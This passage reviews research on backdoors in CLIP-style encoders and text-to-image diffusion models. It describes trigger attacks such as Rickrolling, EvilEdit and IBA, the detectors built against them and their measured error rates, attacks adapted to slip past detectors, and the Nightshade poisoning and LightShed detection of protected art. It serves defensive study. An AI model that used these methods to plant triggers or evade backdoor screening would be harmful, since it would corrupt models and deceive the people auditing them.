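*DeDe* (Hou, Li and Yao, 2024) trains a decoder to reconstruct a whole image from the encoder's embedding of it and a few randomly chosen patches. The patches supply local details such as colour and texture, while the embedding indicates what the picture shows.

If a trigger gives a cat photo the embedding of an aeroplane, the decoder receives that embedding along with some patches of fur, and may produce a cat-coloured aeroplane or something meaningless. Both differ from the input, and DeDe flags images with a large difference. The few visible patches usually miss most of the trigger, so the decoder is unlikely to learn the backdoor's mapping itself.

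The defender needs unlabelled images to train the decoder. These can come from a public dataset, or even from the poisoned training data if less than 1% of it is poisoned. The signal weakens if the decoder reconstructs clean images badly, which is more likely with complicated scenes or when the decoder's training images differ from the encoder's.

### BackdoorIDS: covering the image piece by piece

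*BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) needs no extra images. It divides the input into 256 squares and covers them one at a time in random order, computing an embedding at each step, until three quarters are covered. A clean image's embedding changes gradually as content disappears, but a triggered image's embedding hardly changes at first, because the trigger determines it almost alone. Once the method has covered enough of the trigger, the embedding jumps to one that reflects the rest of the scene.

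To detect the jump, BackdoorIDS averages the cosine distances between the first five embeddings $e_1,\dots,e_5$ and multiplies the result by a constant $s$:

$$r=\frac{s}{20}\sum_{i\ne j}\big[1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\big]$$

It then uses $r$ as the radius for DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points connected by dense chains of neighbours. It classifies the image as clean if DBSCAN finds one group and as triggered if it finds more. For CLIP, $s$ is 50, so if a clean image's first five embeddings are 0.002 apart on average, the radius is 0.1, which is wide enough to keep gradually drifting embeddings in one group. If a triggered image's first five are 0.0002 apart, the radius is 0.01, and a later jump of 0.4 splits the embeddings into separate groups.

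The group compared its method with DeDe and with PatchProcessing, which drops and shuffles parts of the image and checks whether the predicted label changes. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of triggered images caught and the second is the percentage of clean images flagged. LLaVA-1.5 is a vision-language model that uses CLIP as its image encoder.

| Attack and model | PatchProcessing | DeDe | BackdoorIDS |
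|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder, ResNet-18 | 84.3 / 22.7 | 89.0 / 18.5 | 95.8 / 17.4 |
| Drupe, ResNet-34 | 74.7 / 25.1 | 69.9 / 20.9 | 82.8 / 19.2 |
| BadCLIP, CLIP ResNet-50 | 63.1 / 31.8 | 70.2 / 25.3 | 93.1 / 28.4 |
| BadCLIP, CLIP ViT-B/32 | 83.0 / 26.8 | 55.1 / 28.0 | 95.8 / 25.8 |
| BadVision, LLaVA-1.5 | 41.0 / 27.5 | 7.0 / 29.7 | 97.0 / 23.8 |

In the last row, DeDe flagged clean images more often than triggered ones. These are a competitor's measurements, made with a decoder trained on small STL-10 images, so they may understate DeDe's performance with better-matched data.

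BackdoorIDS detects BadCLIP much better than BDetCLIP does. Its result on ResNet-50 corresponds to an AUC of about 82%, compared with BDetCLIP's 69%, although the attack setups differ. BackdoorIDS also wrongly flags about one clean image in four. If rejected images count as errors, the accuracy of the ViT-B/32 model falls from 61.4% to 46.9%. Some clean images probably behave like triggered ones because a single small object determines their embedding until a square covers it.

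A coarser grid of 64 squares reduced false alarms on ViT-B/32 from 25.8% to 6.7%, but also lowered detection from 95.8% to 86.4%. It needs a quarter as many encoder runs. With the default grid, screening takes about 0.2 seconds per image for CLIP on an RTX 4090 graphics card and 3.2 seconds for LLaVA, which takes 9.9 seconds to answer.

Compression can erase the signal. BackdoorIDS detected none of BadCLIP's triggered images after they were saved as JPEG files at a quality setting below 40. Websites usually recompress images less heavily than that.

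### CLIPGuard: repainting the suspicious region

CLIPGuard, the method in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*, also covers parts of the image, but one grid cell at a time, and it tries to repair the image instead of rejecting it. It measures how far the embedding moves when each cell disappears. In the most sensitive cells, a segmentation model outlines separate regions, and an inpainting program fills each one with plausible background. If $\hat x_s$ is the image with region $s$ repainted and $T$ is the set of the $k$ captions that best match the original, the region's score is

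$$\text{Score}(s)=\alpha\,\|f(\hat x_s)-f(x)\|_2+\frac{\beta}{k}\sum_{t\in T}\big[\text{sim}(x,t)-\text{sim}(\hat x_s,t)\big]$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight each part. A patch that makes the model match a street scene to "banana" scores high because repainting the patch moves the image's embedding and lowers its similarity to "banana". But repainting the dog in an ordinary dog photo also moves the embedding and lowers its similarity to "dog", so the method depends on a threshold that separates triggers from the real subjects of clean images.

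Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested CLIPGuard against seven attacks on a ViT-B/16 encoder, including BadCLIP and attacks that use printed words or physical objects as triggers. It cut attack success from at least 93% to between 1% and 6%, and clean accuracy usually fell by three to seven points. They report no AUC or false alarm rate, so the loss of clean accuracy is the only sign of how often the method damages clean images. With an 8-by-8 grid, CLIPGuard took 0.16 seconds per image on STL-10 and 0.95 seconds on larger photographs.

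Some of the results are hard to explain. The larger photographs come from Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet categories, yet the undefended models scored only 56% to 62% on it, about what OpenAI's released CLIP scores on all 1,000 categories. CLIPGuard also cut the success rate of Blended triggers to about 6%, although these triggers cover the whole image and repainting one region would leave most of the trigger in place.

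### When one image in a million is triggered

The test sets contained far more triggered images than most services would receive. As with checkpoint tests, false alarms can far outnumber real detections when attacks are rare. If a share $\pi$ of the images is triggered, and a screen catches a share $q$ of those and wrongly flags a share $a$ of the clean ones, the probability that a flagged image is triggered is

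$$P=\frac{\pi q}{\pi q+(1-\pi)a}$$

In the BackdoorIDS tests, 5% of the images contained a trigger. At the rates for ViT-B/32, about one in six flagged images actually contained one.

Suppose a service receives 10 million images a day and one in a million is triggered. The table applies the measured rates for BadCLIP on ViT-B/32 to this traffic and adds a hypothetical screen that catches 90% of triggered images and has the 0.1% false alarm rate calculated above.

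| Screen | Triggered images caught, of 10 | Clean images flagged | Real detections among flagged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeDe | 5.5 | 2.8 million | 1 in 507,000 |
| BackdoorIDS, 256 squares | 9.6 | 2.6 million | 1 in 269,000 |
| BackdoorIDS, 64 squares | 8.6 | 667,000 | 1 in 77,000 |
| Hypothetical screen | 9 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,100 |

No service could review 2.6 million images a day by hand, and rejecting them would block a quarter of its ordinary traffic. Running BackdoorIDS with the default grid would also occupy about 23 graphics cards continuously. False alarms would make up a smaller share of all alarms where attacks are more common. If one image in a thousand were triggered, nearly half of the hypothetical screen's alarms would be real.

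Repairing flagged images, as CLIPGuard does, makes a false alarm less harmful because the user still gets an answer, though sometimes a worse one. A service could also reject an image only if two screens flag it. If their errors were independent, two screens with false alarm rates of 0.1% would both flag one clean image in a million, but both may well flag the same clean photograph if it is unusual.

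If one image in a million is triggered, a detector's false alarm rate must be about one in a million for half of its alarms to be real. Reaching that rate with BDetCLIP's rule for setting the threshold would take about a million clean reference images.

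## Finding and removing backdoors in text-to-image diffusion models

The screens for CLIP look for triggers in images, but the trigger for an image generator is usually in the prompt.

### How the backdoors get in

An attacker can put poisoned pairs in the training data, tamper with the text encoder, edit the weights directly, or publish an add-on. The add-on is often a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small file of weight changes that users load into a model to give it a new style or character. Researchers test most defenses on the following attacks:

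| Attack | What the attacker changes | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | Text encoder | A look-alike character, such as a Cyrillic "o" |
| IBA | Text encoder | A sentence structure |
| EvilEdit | Weights that link text to image | An ordinary phrase, such as "beautiful cat" |
| VillanDiffusion | LoRA add-on | A word, such as "latte" |
| BadT2I | All weights, by training on poisoned pairs | An invisible character or a whole sentence |
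| Personalization | A new word or fine-tuned weights, learned from a few pictures | A placeholder, such as "[V]" |

*Trigger without Trace* (2025) introduces IBA, whose trigger is the hardest to spot by reading the prompt. The prompt "The child at table drew on big paper" activates the backdoor, but the same words in their usual order do not.

*BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared nine attacks on the same set of tests, using GPT-4o to judge most of the images. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Rickrolling turned dogs into cats 97% of the time, but only 5.5% of the other details in the prompts still appeared. EvilEdit succeeded 61% of the time and preserved 85% of the details. It took 17 seconds and needed no training data. An attack that replaces the whole image is easier to detect than one that swaps a single object.

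Nearly all of these attackers control the training or the weights. Even BadT2I adds a term to the training loss. The benchmark includes one attack that works only by poisoning part of a dataset. It placed its patch in just 34% of pictures, and the resulting model drew only 19% of what clean prompts described. Data-only poisoning of image generators takes other forms, including the logo attack described earlier and Nightshade, which disrupts a whole concept. The detection results below mainly concern people who download a model, and provide little evidence about trainers who scrape poisoned pairs.

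### How cross-attention links words to regions

Many detectors read the model's cross-attention, which connects the words of the prompt to regions of the picture. In Stable Diffusion 1.x, a network called a U-Net predicts the noise. At denoising step $t$ it computes

$$M_t=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{Q_tK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right),\qquad \text{output}=M_tV$$

Each row of $Q_t$ comes from one position in the image, and each row of $K$ and $V$ comes from one token of the prompt. The rows of $Q_t$ and $K$ have length $d$. The softmax turns the scores at each position into weights that add up to 1. If a position has a score of 2 for "dog" and 1 for "beach", the weights are 0.73 and 0.27, so the position receives information mostly from "dog".

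The column of $M_t$ for "dog" maps how strongly each position attends to that word. With a clean prompt, the map usually highlights the area where the dog will appear. The markers at the start and end of the prompt also have maps, and the end marker summarizes the whole prompt.

### Detectors that read the attention maps

*T2IShield* (2024) relies on what it calls the Assimilation Phenomenon, in which a trigger makes the cross-attention maps of all the tokens look alike. It has two tests for this effect. The simpler one, FTT, measures how much the maps differ using the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries), and the other, CDA, analyses their covariances. After flagging a prompt, T2IShield searches for the trigger token and edits the model to neutralize it. AMDET looks for a similar effect inside the text encoder.

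Detecting backdoors by checking whether the attention maps of different words merge works best when the trigger determines the whole image. If the trigger replaces only one object, the other words' maps still match their own regions. Lin et al. saw the maps merge under the VillanDiffusion attack but not under EvilEdit.

The researchers behind T2IShield then turned to how the maps change over time. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found that with a clean prompt, the end marker's map changes faster than the average map, which they attribute to attention moving from the summary to individual words. With a trigger, it changes more slowly. The simpler version of their method, DAA-I, adds up the difference over a few early steps:

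$$\text{DAA-I}=\sum_{j=t}^{t+s}\left[\|M_L^{j+1}-M_L^{j}\|_F-\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{i=1}^{L-1}\|M_i^{j+1}-M_i^{j}\|_F\right]$$

Here $M_i^j$ is the map of token $i$ at step $j$, and token $L$ is the end marker. Suppose the other maps change by 0.008 on average in each of three steps. If the end marker's map changes by 0.010 each time, the score is 0.006. If it changes by 0.006 each time, the score is −0.006, which is below DAA-I's threshold of 0.00048, so DAA-I flags the prompt. A second version, DAA-S, also models how the maps influence one another. It takes 0.4 seconds per prompt, compared with about 3.2 for T2IShield, because it needs only the first few denoising steps.

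*Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, by Li, Li and colleagues (2026), describes SET, which disturbs the attention and measures the reaction. It multiplies the attention scores $S$ by a factor $\lambda$ before the softmax:

$$R^{\lambda}=\text{softmax}(\lambda S)\,V$$

The position above can illustrate why this might expose a trigger. If "dog" has a value of 1 and "beach" a value of 0, the output is 0.73. Scaling by 0.2 lowers it to 0.55, and scaling by 7 raises it to almost 1. If a trigger leads the next token by 5 points instead of 1, the output starts at 0.99, falls to 0.73 when scaled by 0.2, and hardly changes when scaled by 7. The triggered prompt therefore reacts more than the clean one to the weak scaling and less to the strong scaling.

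SET records such changes for five scaling factors, several layers and the first five denoising steps. A small network trained on 1,000 clean prompts learns to map their changes into a compact region, and SET flags any prompt that falls outside it. The paper proves that clean and triggered prompts separate for factors close to 1, but SET uses factors from 0.2 to 20. The proof also assumes that the average sensitivities of clean and triggered prompts differ.

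Both groups tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Wang's group used a total of 6,500 triggered and 6,500 clean prompts, including some for tuning the detector. It kept a triggered prompt only if the attack worked on it. Li's group used about 1,000 prompts per attack, half of them triggered. The table gives the AUC in percent.

| Attack | T2IShield (FTT), Wang's test | DAA-S, Wang's test | T2IShield (FTT), Li's test | DAA-S, Li's test | SET, Li's test |
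|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 96.0 | 99.6 |
| VillanDiffusion | 88.9 | 99.5 | 73.3 | 82.0 | 99.6 |
| BadT2I | 59.9 | 61.3 | 72.3 | 97.3 | 99.9 |
| EvilEdit | 57.1 | 80.2 | 36.3 | 76.6 | 83.4 |
| IBA | 94.1 | 97.5 | 40.9 | 78.3 | 92.9 |
| Average | 80.0 | 87.7 | 64.5 | 86.0 | 95.1 |

DAA-S's clearest gain over T2IShield in its own test was on EvilEdit. In SET's test, the largest gains over DAA-S were on VillanDiffusion and IBA. Some results differ sharply between the two tests, especially those for T2IShield on IBA (94.1% versus 40.9%) and DAA-S on BadT2I (61.3% versus 97.3%). Differences in triggers and targets may explain this.

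Wang's group also reports the F1 score, which combines the share of triggered prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct. DAA-S leads 79.5% to 41.5% on this score, but the gap overstates the improvement. On IBA, T2IShield had an F1 score of 0.7% despite an AUC of 94%, so it separated triggered prompts from clean ones well but used the wrong threshold. DAA's thresholds came from other backdoors made with the same five attacks, an advantage a real defender wouldn't have.

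SET has a similar problem, with only 65% accuracy on EvilEdit and IBA, where guessing would give 50%. It is also extremely sensitive to its settings. Its average AUC was 95.1% with 1,000 clean training prompts, but 70.1% with 1,500 and worse than guessing with 600 (37.8%) or 1,200 (44.5%). A defender with no triggered prompts could not tell which setting works, so SET's lead in the table is weak evidence that it would work elsewhere.

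Attackers can also target the signal a detector relies on. Wang and colleagues modified the EvilEdit attack to leave the end marker alone. This lowered the AUC of DAA-S only from 86.0% to 82.8%, and the attack's success rate fell from 80% to 56%. *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) describes an attack that plants backdoors for several concepts at once, and reports that neither T2IShield nor DAA detected them reliably across datasets.

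### Detectors that see only the pictures

UFID is a backdoor detector for customers of hosted image generators, who cannot read the model's attention maps. It generates pictures from several altered versions of a prompt and flags the prompt if the pictures look too similar. *BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this fails when a backdoor changes an object, patch or style instead of producing one fixed picture. For BadT2I, which makes such changes, the average similarity was 0.76 to 0.77 with the trigger and 0.75 without it. For VillanDiffusion, which produces one fixed picture, it was 0.94 with the trigger and 0.82 without it.

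BlackMirror instead compares the prompt with the generated image. For example, the prompt might be "a dog sleeps on a bed near the window" with an invisible trigger.

1. A language model lists the objects in the prompt: dog, bed and window.
2. A vision-language model lists the objects in the picture several times, and BlackMirror keeps those that appear in at least half of the lists. Here they are a cat, a bed, a window and a lamp.
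3. The bed and window match. The cat and lamp are unexpected, and the dog is missing.
4. BlackMirror randomly removes matching objects from the prompt, which should leave the trigger in place, and generates five new pictures.
5. The vision-language model estimates the probability that each unexpected object is present, or that each missing one is absent. BlackMirror averages these over the five pictures and flags the prompt if the highest average exceeds 0.999.

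The lamp will probably be missing from some of the new pictures, but a cat caused by the backdoor should appear in all of them. Similar questions cover unexpected patches and styles.

Without the second round of pictures, BlackMirror flagged 93% of clean prompts on average. With it, BlackMirror flagged 15.1% of clean prompts and caught 95% of triggered ones across eight attack settings on Stable Diffusion 1.5, while UFID flagged 48.8% and caught 80%. The text of the BlackMirror paper gives a false positive rate below 5% for object replacement, but its table shows 14.3% for BadT2I and 10.3% for EvilEdit.

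The test also seems to have been small. Li and colleagues generated 200 prompts for each pair of original and target, but the published rates are consistent with about 50 prompts per attack, so a single false alarm changes the false-alarm rate by three or four percentage points. In a second test with other targets, BlackMirror caught only 52% of the prompts that BadT2I used to turn motorbikes into bicycles. BlackMirror takes about 25 seconds per prompt on two RTX 3090 graphics cards, mostly to generate the extra images.

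### Watching the noise predictions

An auditor might see more than the pictures without receiving the weights. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, propose that the company running a model give the auditor a log of its noise predictions. Their detector, TNC-Detect, measures how much the prediction $\hat\epsilon_t$ for prompt $c$ changes from one denoising step to the next:

$$\text{TNC}_t(c)=\text{MSE}\big(\hat\epsilon_t(c),\hat\epsilon_{t-1}(c)\big)$$

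MSE is the mean squared error. With clean prompts the change is fairly predictable, but a trigger causes a jump at some steps, where the backdoor pulls the picture towards the attacker's target. The auditor uses 500 clean prompts to find the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ for each step, and flags a prompt if any checked step exceeds

$$\tau_t=\mu_t+k_t\sigma_t$$

The multiplier $k_t$ is 2.5 at the steps where clean predictions vary most and rises to 6 where they vary least. At a highly variable step with $\mu_t = 0.020$ and $\sigma_t = 0.004$, the limit is 0.030. At a steady step with $\mu_t = 0.005$ and $\sigma_t = 0.0005$, it is 0.008. A fixed multiplier of 3 would cause more false alarms at the steady steps.

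TNC-Detect averaged 86% accuracy and an AUC of 91% over five attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4, each tested with 500 clean and 500 triggered prompts. The AUC was 63% for the better version of T2IShield, 65% for UFID and 84% for NaviT2I, which masks the prompt's words one at a time and compares neuron activity at the first denoising step. TNC-Detect was again weakest on EvilEdit (80%) and on a personalization attack (81%).

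TNC-Detect checks only the first 60% of the denoising process, so an attacker might try to hide the backdoor in the rest. When Wang and colleagues trained BadT2I only on those late steps, the attack never worked, because by then the model is only refining details. Penalizing jumps during the attacker's training weakened detection but visibly damaged the images. The detector also becomes unreliable when users change how strongly the model follows the prompt, unless the auditor has a clean baseline for the same setting.

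### Repairing a model from one flagged prompt

The repair step, TNC-Detox, starts from a single prompt that the detector has flagged. A language model writes 100 longer prompts that contain the original word for word, so the trigger survives even though nobody knows what it is. A separate reference model, which must not react to the trigger, draws a picture $x_{\text{ref}}$ for each prompt, and the suspect model draws $x_{\text{poison}}$. TNC-Detox adds noise to both pictures and fine-tunes the suspect model with the loss

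$$L=\|\hat\epsilon(x_{\text{ref},t},t,c)-\epsilon\|^2+0.1\cos\big(\hat\epsilon(x_{\text{ref},t},t,c),\hat\epsilon(x_{\text{poison},t},t,c)\big)$$

The first term trains the model to recover the reference picture from the triggered prompt by predicting the added noise $\epsilon$. The second term pushes the model's predictions for the two pictures apart. Training covers only the part of the denoising process where the detector found the anomaly. It takes 50 updates, or about three minutes on an A100.

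The table shows the results on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of two sets of images, here those generated from clean prompts and those generated by a clean model. A lower FID means a closer match.

| Attack | Success before | Success after | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, invisible character | 100% | 0% | 39.3 | 43.5 |
| BadT2I, sentence | 100% | 0% | 41.2 | 46.6 |
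| EvilEdit | 46.8% | 4% | 36.3 | 44.4 |
| Personalization | 92.9% | 2% | 54.8 | 35.1 |

Image quality fell somewhat for three of the four attacks and improved for the fourth. UCE, an editing method that erases a trigger once it has been located, left the attacks succeeding 23% of the time on average and worsened the average FID from 43 to 90. Restricting the training to the anomalous steps helped, since the attacks still succeeded 30% of the time on average when the same 50 updates were spread over all steps.

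The method works only if the flagged prompt contains a trigger. After a false alarm, none of the 100 new prompts would contain the trigger, so training would not target the backdoor. A model with several backdoors would probably need a flagged prompt for each.

### Reconstructing the trigger from the model

Testing a model before anyone uses it would avoid waiting for a triggered prompt. Researchers have developed this approach mainly for diffusion models that generate pictures from noise alone, without a prompt. An attacker triggers the backdoor in these models by adding a pattern, such as a grey box, to the starting noise. Elijah (2024) uses the resulting shift in the noise distribution to search for the pattern, a step called trigger inversion, then retrains the model to remove the pattern's effect. Its successors TERD, Diff-Cleanse and PureDiffusion also reconstruct the trigger, and some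 prune the affected parts of the network.

Lin and colleagues tested Elijah on models trained on CIFAR-10. They measured the mean squared error between the attacker's target picture and the model's output, so a larger error means a weaker backdoor. Elijah raised the error from 0.02 to 0.36 for the BadDiffusion attack, from 0.03 to 0.16 for VillanDiffusion and only from 0.07 to 0.11 for TrojDiff. It had no effect on an attack with an invisible trigger. TERD, used to screen the starting noise, correctly classified every clean and triggered input for the first three attacks. The benchmark includes no TERD result for the invisible trigger.

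These searches adjust a continuous pattern, but a prompt's trigger consists of discrete words or characters. AMDET avoids this problem by adjusting a vector, but it tests only the text encoder, so it could in principle find a backdoor like Rickrolling's but not EvilEdit's, which is in the U-Net.

Removing a backdoor isn't easy even when the trigger is known. In the *Backdoor Sentinel* tests, the EvilEdit attack made "beautiful dog" produce a zebra. Erasing the phrase's link to zebras doesn't restore its link to dogs, so the repaired model may draw neither animal.

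In BackdoorDM's test, T2IShield's repair cut the success rate of all five object-replacement attacks to zero. But it also cut accuracy on clean prompts from between 71% and 84% to zero, leaving the models useless. Exact zeros throughout could also point to a fault in the benchmark's implementation.

The same benchmark tested a defense that needs less computation, which changes words or characters in every prompt before it reaches the model. This cut the success rate of one personalization attack from 89% to 40% and of EvilEdit from 61% to 45%, but Rickrolling's rose from 97% to 100% and BadT2I's from 40% to 83%. Accuracy on clean prompts barely changed in these tests, although *Trigger without Trace* says the method greatly reduces the quality of images generated from clean prompts.

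### Results on newer generators

Most of these experiments use Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5. Wang, Gu and colleagues also tested SDXL, a larger U-Net model, and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which replaces the U-Net with a transformer. The table gives accuracy and AUC in percent. The first three rows average results over the same four attacks, and the last row covers only the two versions of BadT2I.

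| Model | NaviT2I | TNC-Detect |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 70.5 / 80.5 | 83.6 / 88.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 70.7 / 78.0 | 83.5 / 85.6 |
| SDXL | 68.7 / 76.3 | 78.5 / 82.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 51.2 / 50.5 | 81.1 / 87.6 |

The result in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because BadT2I was among the easier attacks for TNC-Detect to catch. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, TNC-Detect's accuracy against the same two versions of BadT2I was 92.5%. NaviT2I did no better than guessing on Stable Diffusion 3, which uses a transformer. Stable Diffusion 3 doesn't predict noise directly, so TNC-Detect was changed to compare successive states of the picture instead. On SDXL, TNC-Detect's AUC for EvilEdit was only 65%. The repair step transferred better, leaving the four attacks on SDXL with success rates between 0% and 5.5%.

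T2IShield, DAA and SET would need more adaptation because they read cross-attention maps from a U-Net, while Stable Diffusion 3 processes text and image tokens together in shared attention layers. DAA's test on other models covered only the Rickrolling attack on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Realistic Vision 6, a heavily fine-tuned model.

*Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) extends testing to Stable Diffusion 3.5, another transformer, and includes Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. It uses 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered prompts per attack and also scores whether the defense identifies every trigger token.

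The attacks don't always transfer between models. When Lin's group switched from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 2.0, BadT2I's success rate at replacing objects fell from 40% to 8%, and a personalization attack's rate fell from 51% to 4%. Rickrolling still replaced objects 84% of the time, and the success rate of its version that turns pictures black and white stayed at about 96%.

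## How model trainers counter Glaze and Nightshade

Some artists alter the pictures they publish so that image generators learn the wrong thing from them. A research group at the University of Chicago develops the two best-known tools, Glaze and Nightshade. Both add a protective perturbation, a change to the image that people barely notice. Glaze is meant to stop others from copying an artist's style, while Nightshade damages what a model learns about a subject, such as dogs. According to the project page of LightShed, a program that removes these perturbations, the two tools have been downloaded more than 8.8 million times in total.

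A trainer can exclude the altered images, regenerate them to remove the perturbation, or train a network to find and subtract it. A developer cleaning a web corpus can use these methods, and so can someone trying to imitate an artist who has refused permission.

### How Glaze disguises a style

Imitators usually fine-tune a released model on an artist's work. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) say in *Glaze* that 20 pictures and less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card can be enough. Glaze targets the encoder $\Phi$, which turns each picture into the compressed features that Stable Diffusion works on.

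Glaze picks a style $T$ that differs clearly from the artist's own and has a style-transfer model redraw the artwork $x$ in that style. The redrawn picture, $\Omega(x,T)$, keeps the subject and the layout. Glaze then searches for a perturbation $\delta$ that gives the original almost the same features as the redrawn version:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\Phi(x+\delta)-\Phi(\Omega(x,T))\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{LPIPS}(x+\delta,\,x)<p$$

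LPIPS estimates how different two pictures look to a person, and $p$ is the largest difference allowed. Since the two pictures differ mainly in style, the perturbation changes little else. A realistic charcoal portrait might still look like one to people but have the features of an abstract painting. A model fine-tuned on such portraits learns to associate the artist's name with abstract painting.

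Shan and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the work of four living and 195 historical artists, then asked working artists to judge imitations of 13 of those artists. Without Glaze, the judges considered an artist protected about 4% of the time. With Glaze, the protection rate was 94% for the living artists and 93% for the historical ones. The rate was still 87% when only a quarter of the imitator's training pictures were treated with Glaze. It stayed above 85% when the imitator added noise to the pictures or compressed them, and then restored the quality of the output.

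The judges also counted ugly imitations as successful protection, so some of these results may reflect poor restoration tools more than a hidden style. Better tools could change the results.

More than 92% of the 1,156 artists surveyed were willing to post pictures with perturbations as large as those used in these tests. About a third would have accepted perturbations four times as large, which are plainly visible.

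### How Nightshade changes the meaning of a word

Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, use a similar optimization with a different target. To attack the word "dog", the tool takes a photograph of a dog with an accurate caption and a generated picture of a cat, $x_{\text{cat}}$. It then looks for a small perturbation that minimizes

$$\|\Phi(x+\delta)-\Phi(x_{\text{cat}})\|$$

A dog photo altered by Nightshade still looks like a dog to people, but the generator trains on something close to a cat. With enough of these image-caption pairs, it draws cats when users ask for dogs. This is clean-label poisoning, meaning the caption matches the visible image, so a CLIP-score filter finds no mismatch. Writing new captions doesn't help either, because an accurate new caption would again say "dog".

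A corpus may contain billions of images but only a few thousand of a particular subject, so an attacker needs few poisoned images to corrupt that subject. In the group's tests, about 50 to 200 Nightshade images were enough to corrupt a concept, and fewer than 100 were enough for SDXL. The damage also spread to related words. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma, 2025) gives the example of an attack on "dog" that also affects "puppy" and "wolf". Attacking many concepts at once could make a model useless for any prompt.

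These numbers come from small training runs. The group trained one model from scratch on a million images and further trained released models on 100,000. In a run of 100,000 images, 100 poisons make up 0.1% of the data, which is ten times the poison rate of the usual patch backdoor on CLIP, but they would make up only 0.00001% of a billion-image corpus.

The number of poisoned images needed also grew with the number of clean images of the same concept, and was about 2% of that number. If that ratio holds at web scale, corrupting a subject with 5,000 clean images would take 100 poisoned ones, and corrupting a subject with 5 million would take 100,000. An attacker would then have to poison a certain share of one concept's images, rather than a fixed number of images or a fixed share of the corpus, so rare subjects would be easier to corrupt than common ones such as dogs.

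### Detecting protected images and dropping them

A developer with billions of images can discard the protected ones without much loss, if it can find them. Early detectors did this badly. Shan and colleagues gave one detector 20 original works by an artist and tested whether it could identify Glaze-protected works by the same artist. It found fewer than 53% of them, and more than a third of the images it flagged were unprotected. The filters they tried against Nightshade also had limited effect.

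*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) had much more success by learning from examples. The protection tools are free to download, so anyone can run them on ordinary pictures to get matching versions with and without the perturbation. LightShed uses these pairs to train a network to output only a picture's perturbation. For an unprotected picture, the output should be almost blank.

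As Martin and colleagues describe it, LightShed then measures the Shannon entropy of the output, which says how varied its values are:

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of pixels with value $k$. A blank output has an entropy of 0. If half the pixels were 0, a quarter were 1 and a quarter were −1, the entropy would be 1.5. LightShed flags a picture if the entropy exceeds a threshold.

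Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade images and flagged no clean ones. If a billion-image corpus contained 100,000 Nightshade images, LightShed would miss about 20 at that rate, fewer than the group behind Nightshade needed to poison a single concept. The true false alarm rate may not be zero. If a test on 10,000 clean images produced no false alarms, for example, the rate could still be as high as 0.03%, or 300,000 images in a billion. Losing that many would hardly matter to a trainer with a billion images.

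Martin's group examined why the perturbations are so easy to detect. They split protected images into waves of different frequencies and directions. Random noise would spread over all of them, but Glaze and Nightshade concentrated their changes along the directions already dominant in the picture. The perturbations were also closely tied to the image's content and followed regular patterns. That regularity helps hide them from people, but it also lets a network learn to detect them. Applying both tools to the same picture made the pattern easier to detect.

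An updated tool could produce a different pattern, but once it was released, trainers could use it to generate new examples. The Glaze developers keep their source code private to make such attacks harder, but this offers little protection against a method that needs only the program's output.

If an artist only wants to be left out of the training data, it is a good result when the trainer detects the perturbation and drops the image. The perturbation then works as a "do not use" label. The artist loses only if the trainer removes the perturbation and uses the image anyway.

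### Regenerating the picture

To purify a protected picture, the trainer disturbs it, usually with random noise, and then uses a generator trained on ordinary pictures to fill in plausible detail. The perturbation rarely survives this because it is a precise pattern, but the subject and the broad features of the style usually do. Some of the artist's own fine detail may also disappear.

IMPRESS, which Cao and colleagues published in 2023, was the first such method aimed at these tools. A protected picture changes more than a clean one when Stable Diffusion's autoencoder compresses and reconstructs it, so IMPRESS adjusts the picture until reconstruction hardly changes it, while keeping it close to the version the artist published.

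In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, the Glaze team (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested IMPRESS with its inventors' code. Their main objection is that the original tests used artists such as Monet and Van Gogh, whose styles Stable Diffusion had already learned. When the team used IMPRESS on the work of two living artists, Karla Ortiz and Kim Van Deun, the imitations still had many visible flaws. IMPRESS also did poorly on smoothly painted historical works, and it blurred pictures that had no protection.

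The team also objected to using CLIP to judge success, because CLIP can label a very poor imitation of cubism as cubist. The team's own 2023 paper had used a similar measure alongside artists' ratings, but the team dropped that measure in October of that year. The objections are reasonable, but the response supports them with sample pictures from four artists and does not include a survey of viewers.

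In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) ran a larger comparison of three protection tools, Glaze 1.1.1, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, on pictures by five historical and five living artists. For each artist, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 protected pictures and generated images for ten prompts. They did not test Nightshade.

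Five paid online workers compared each imitation trained on protected art with one trained on unprotected art, judging quality and style in separate studies. The success rate is the share of judgments that favoured the imitation trained on protected art. A rate of 50% means the protection made no difference, and a rate near 0% means it worked very well.

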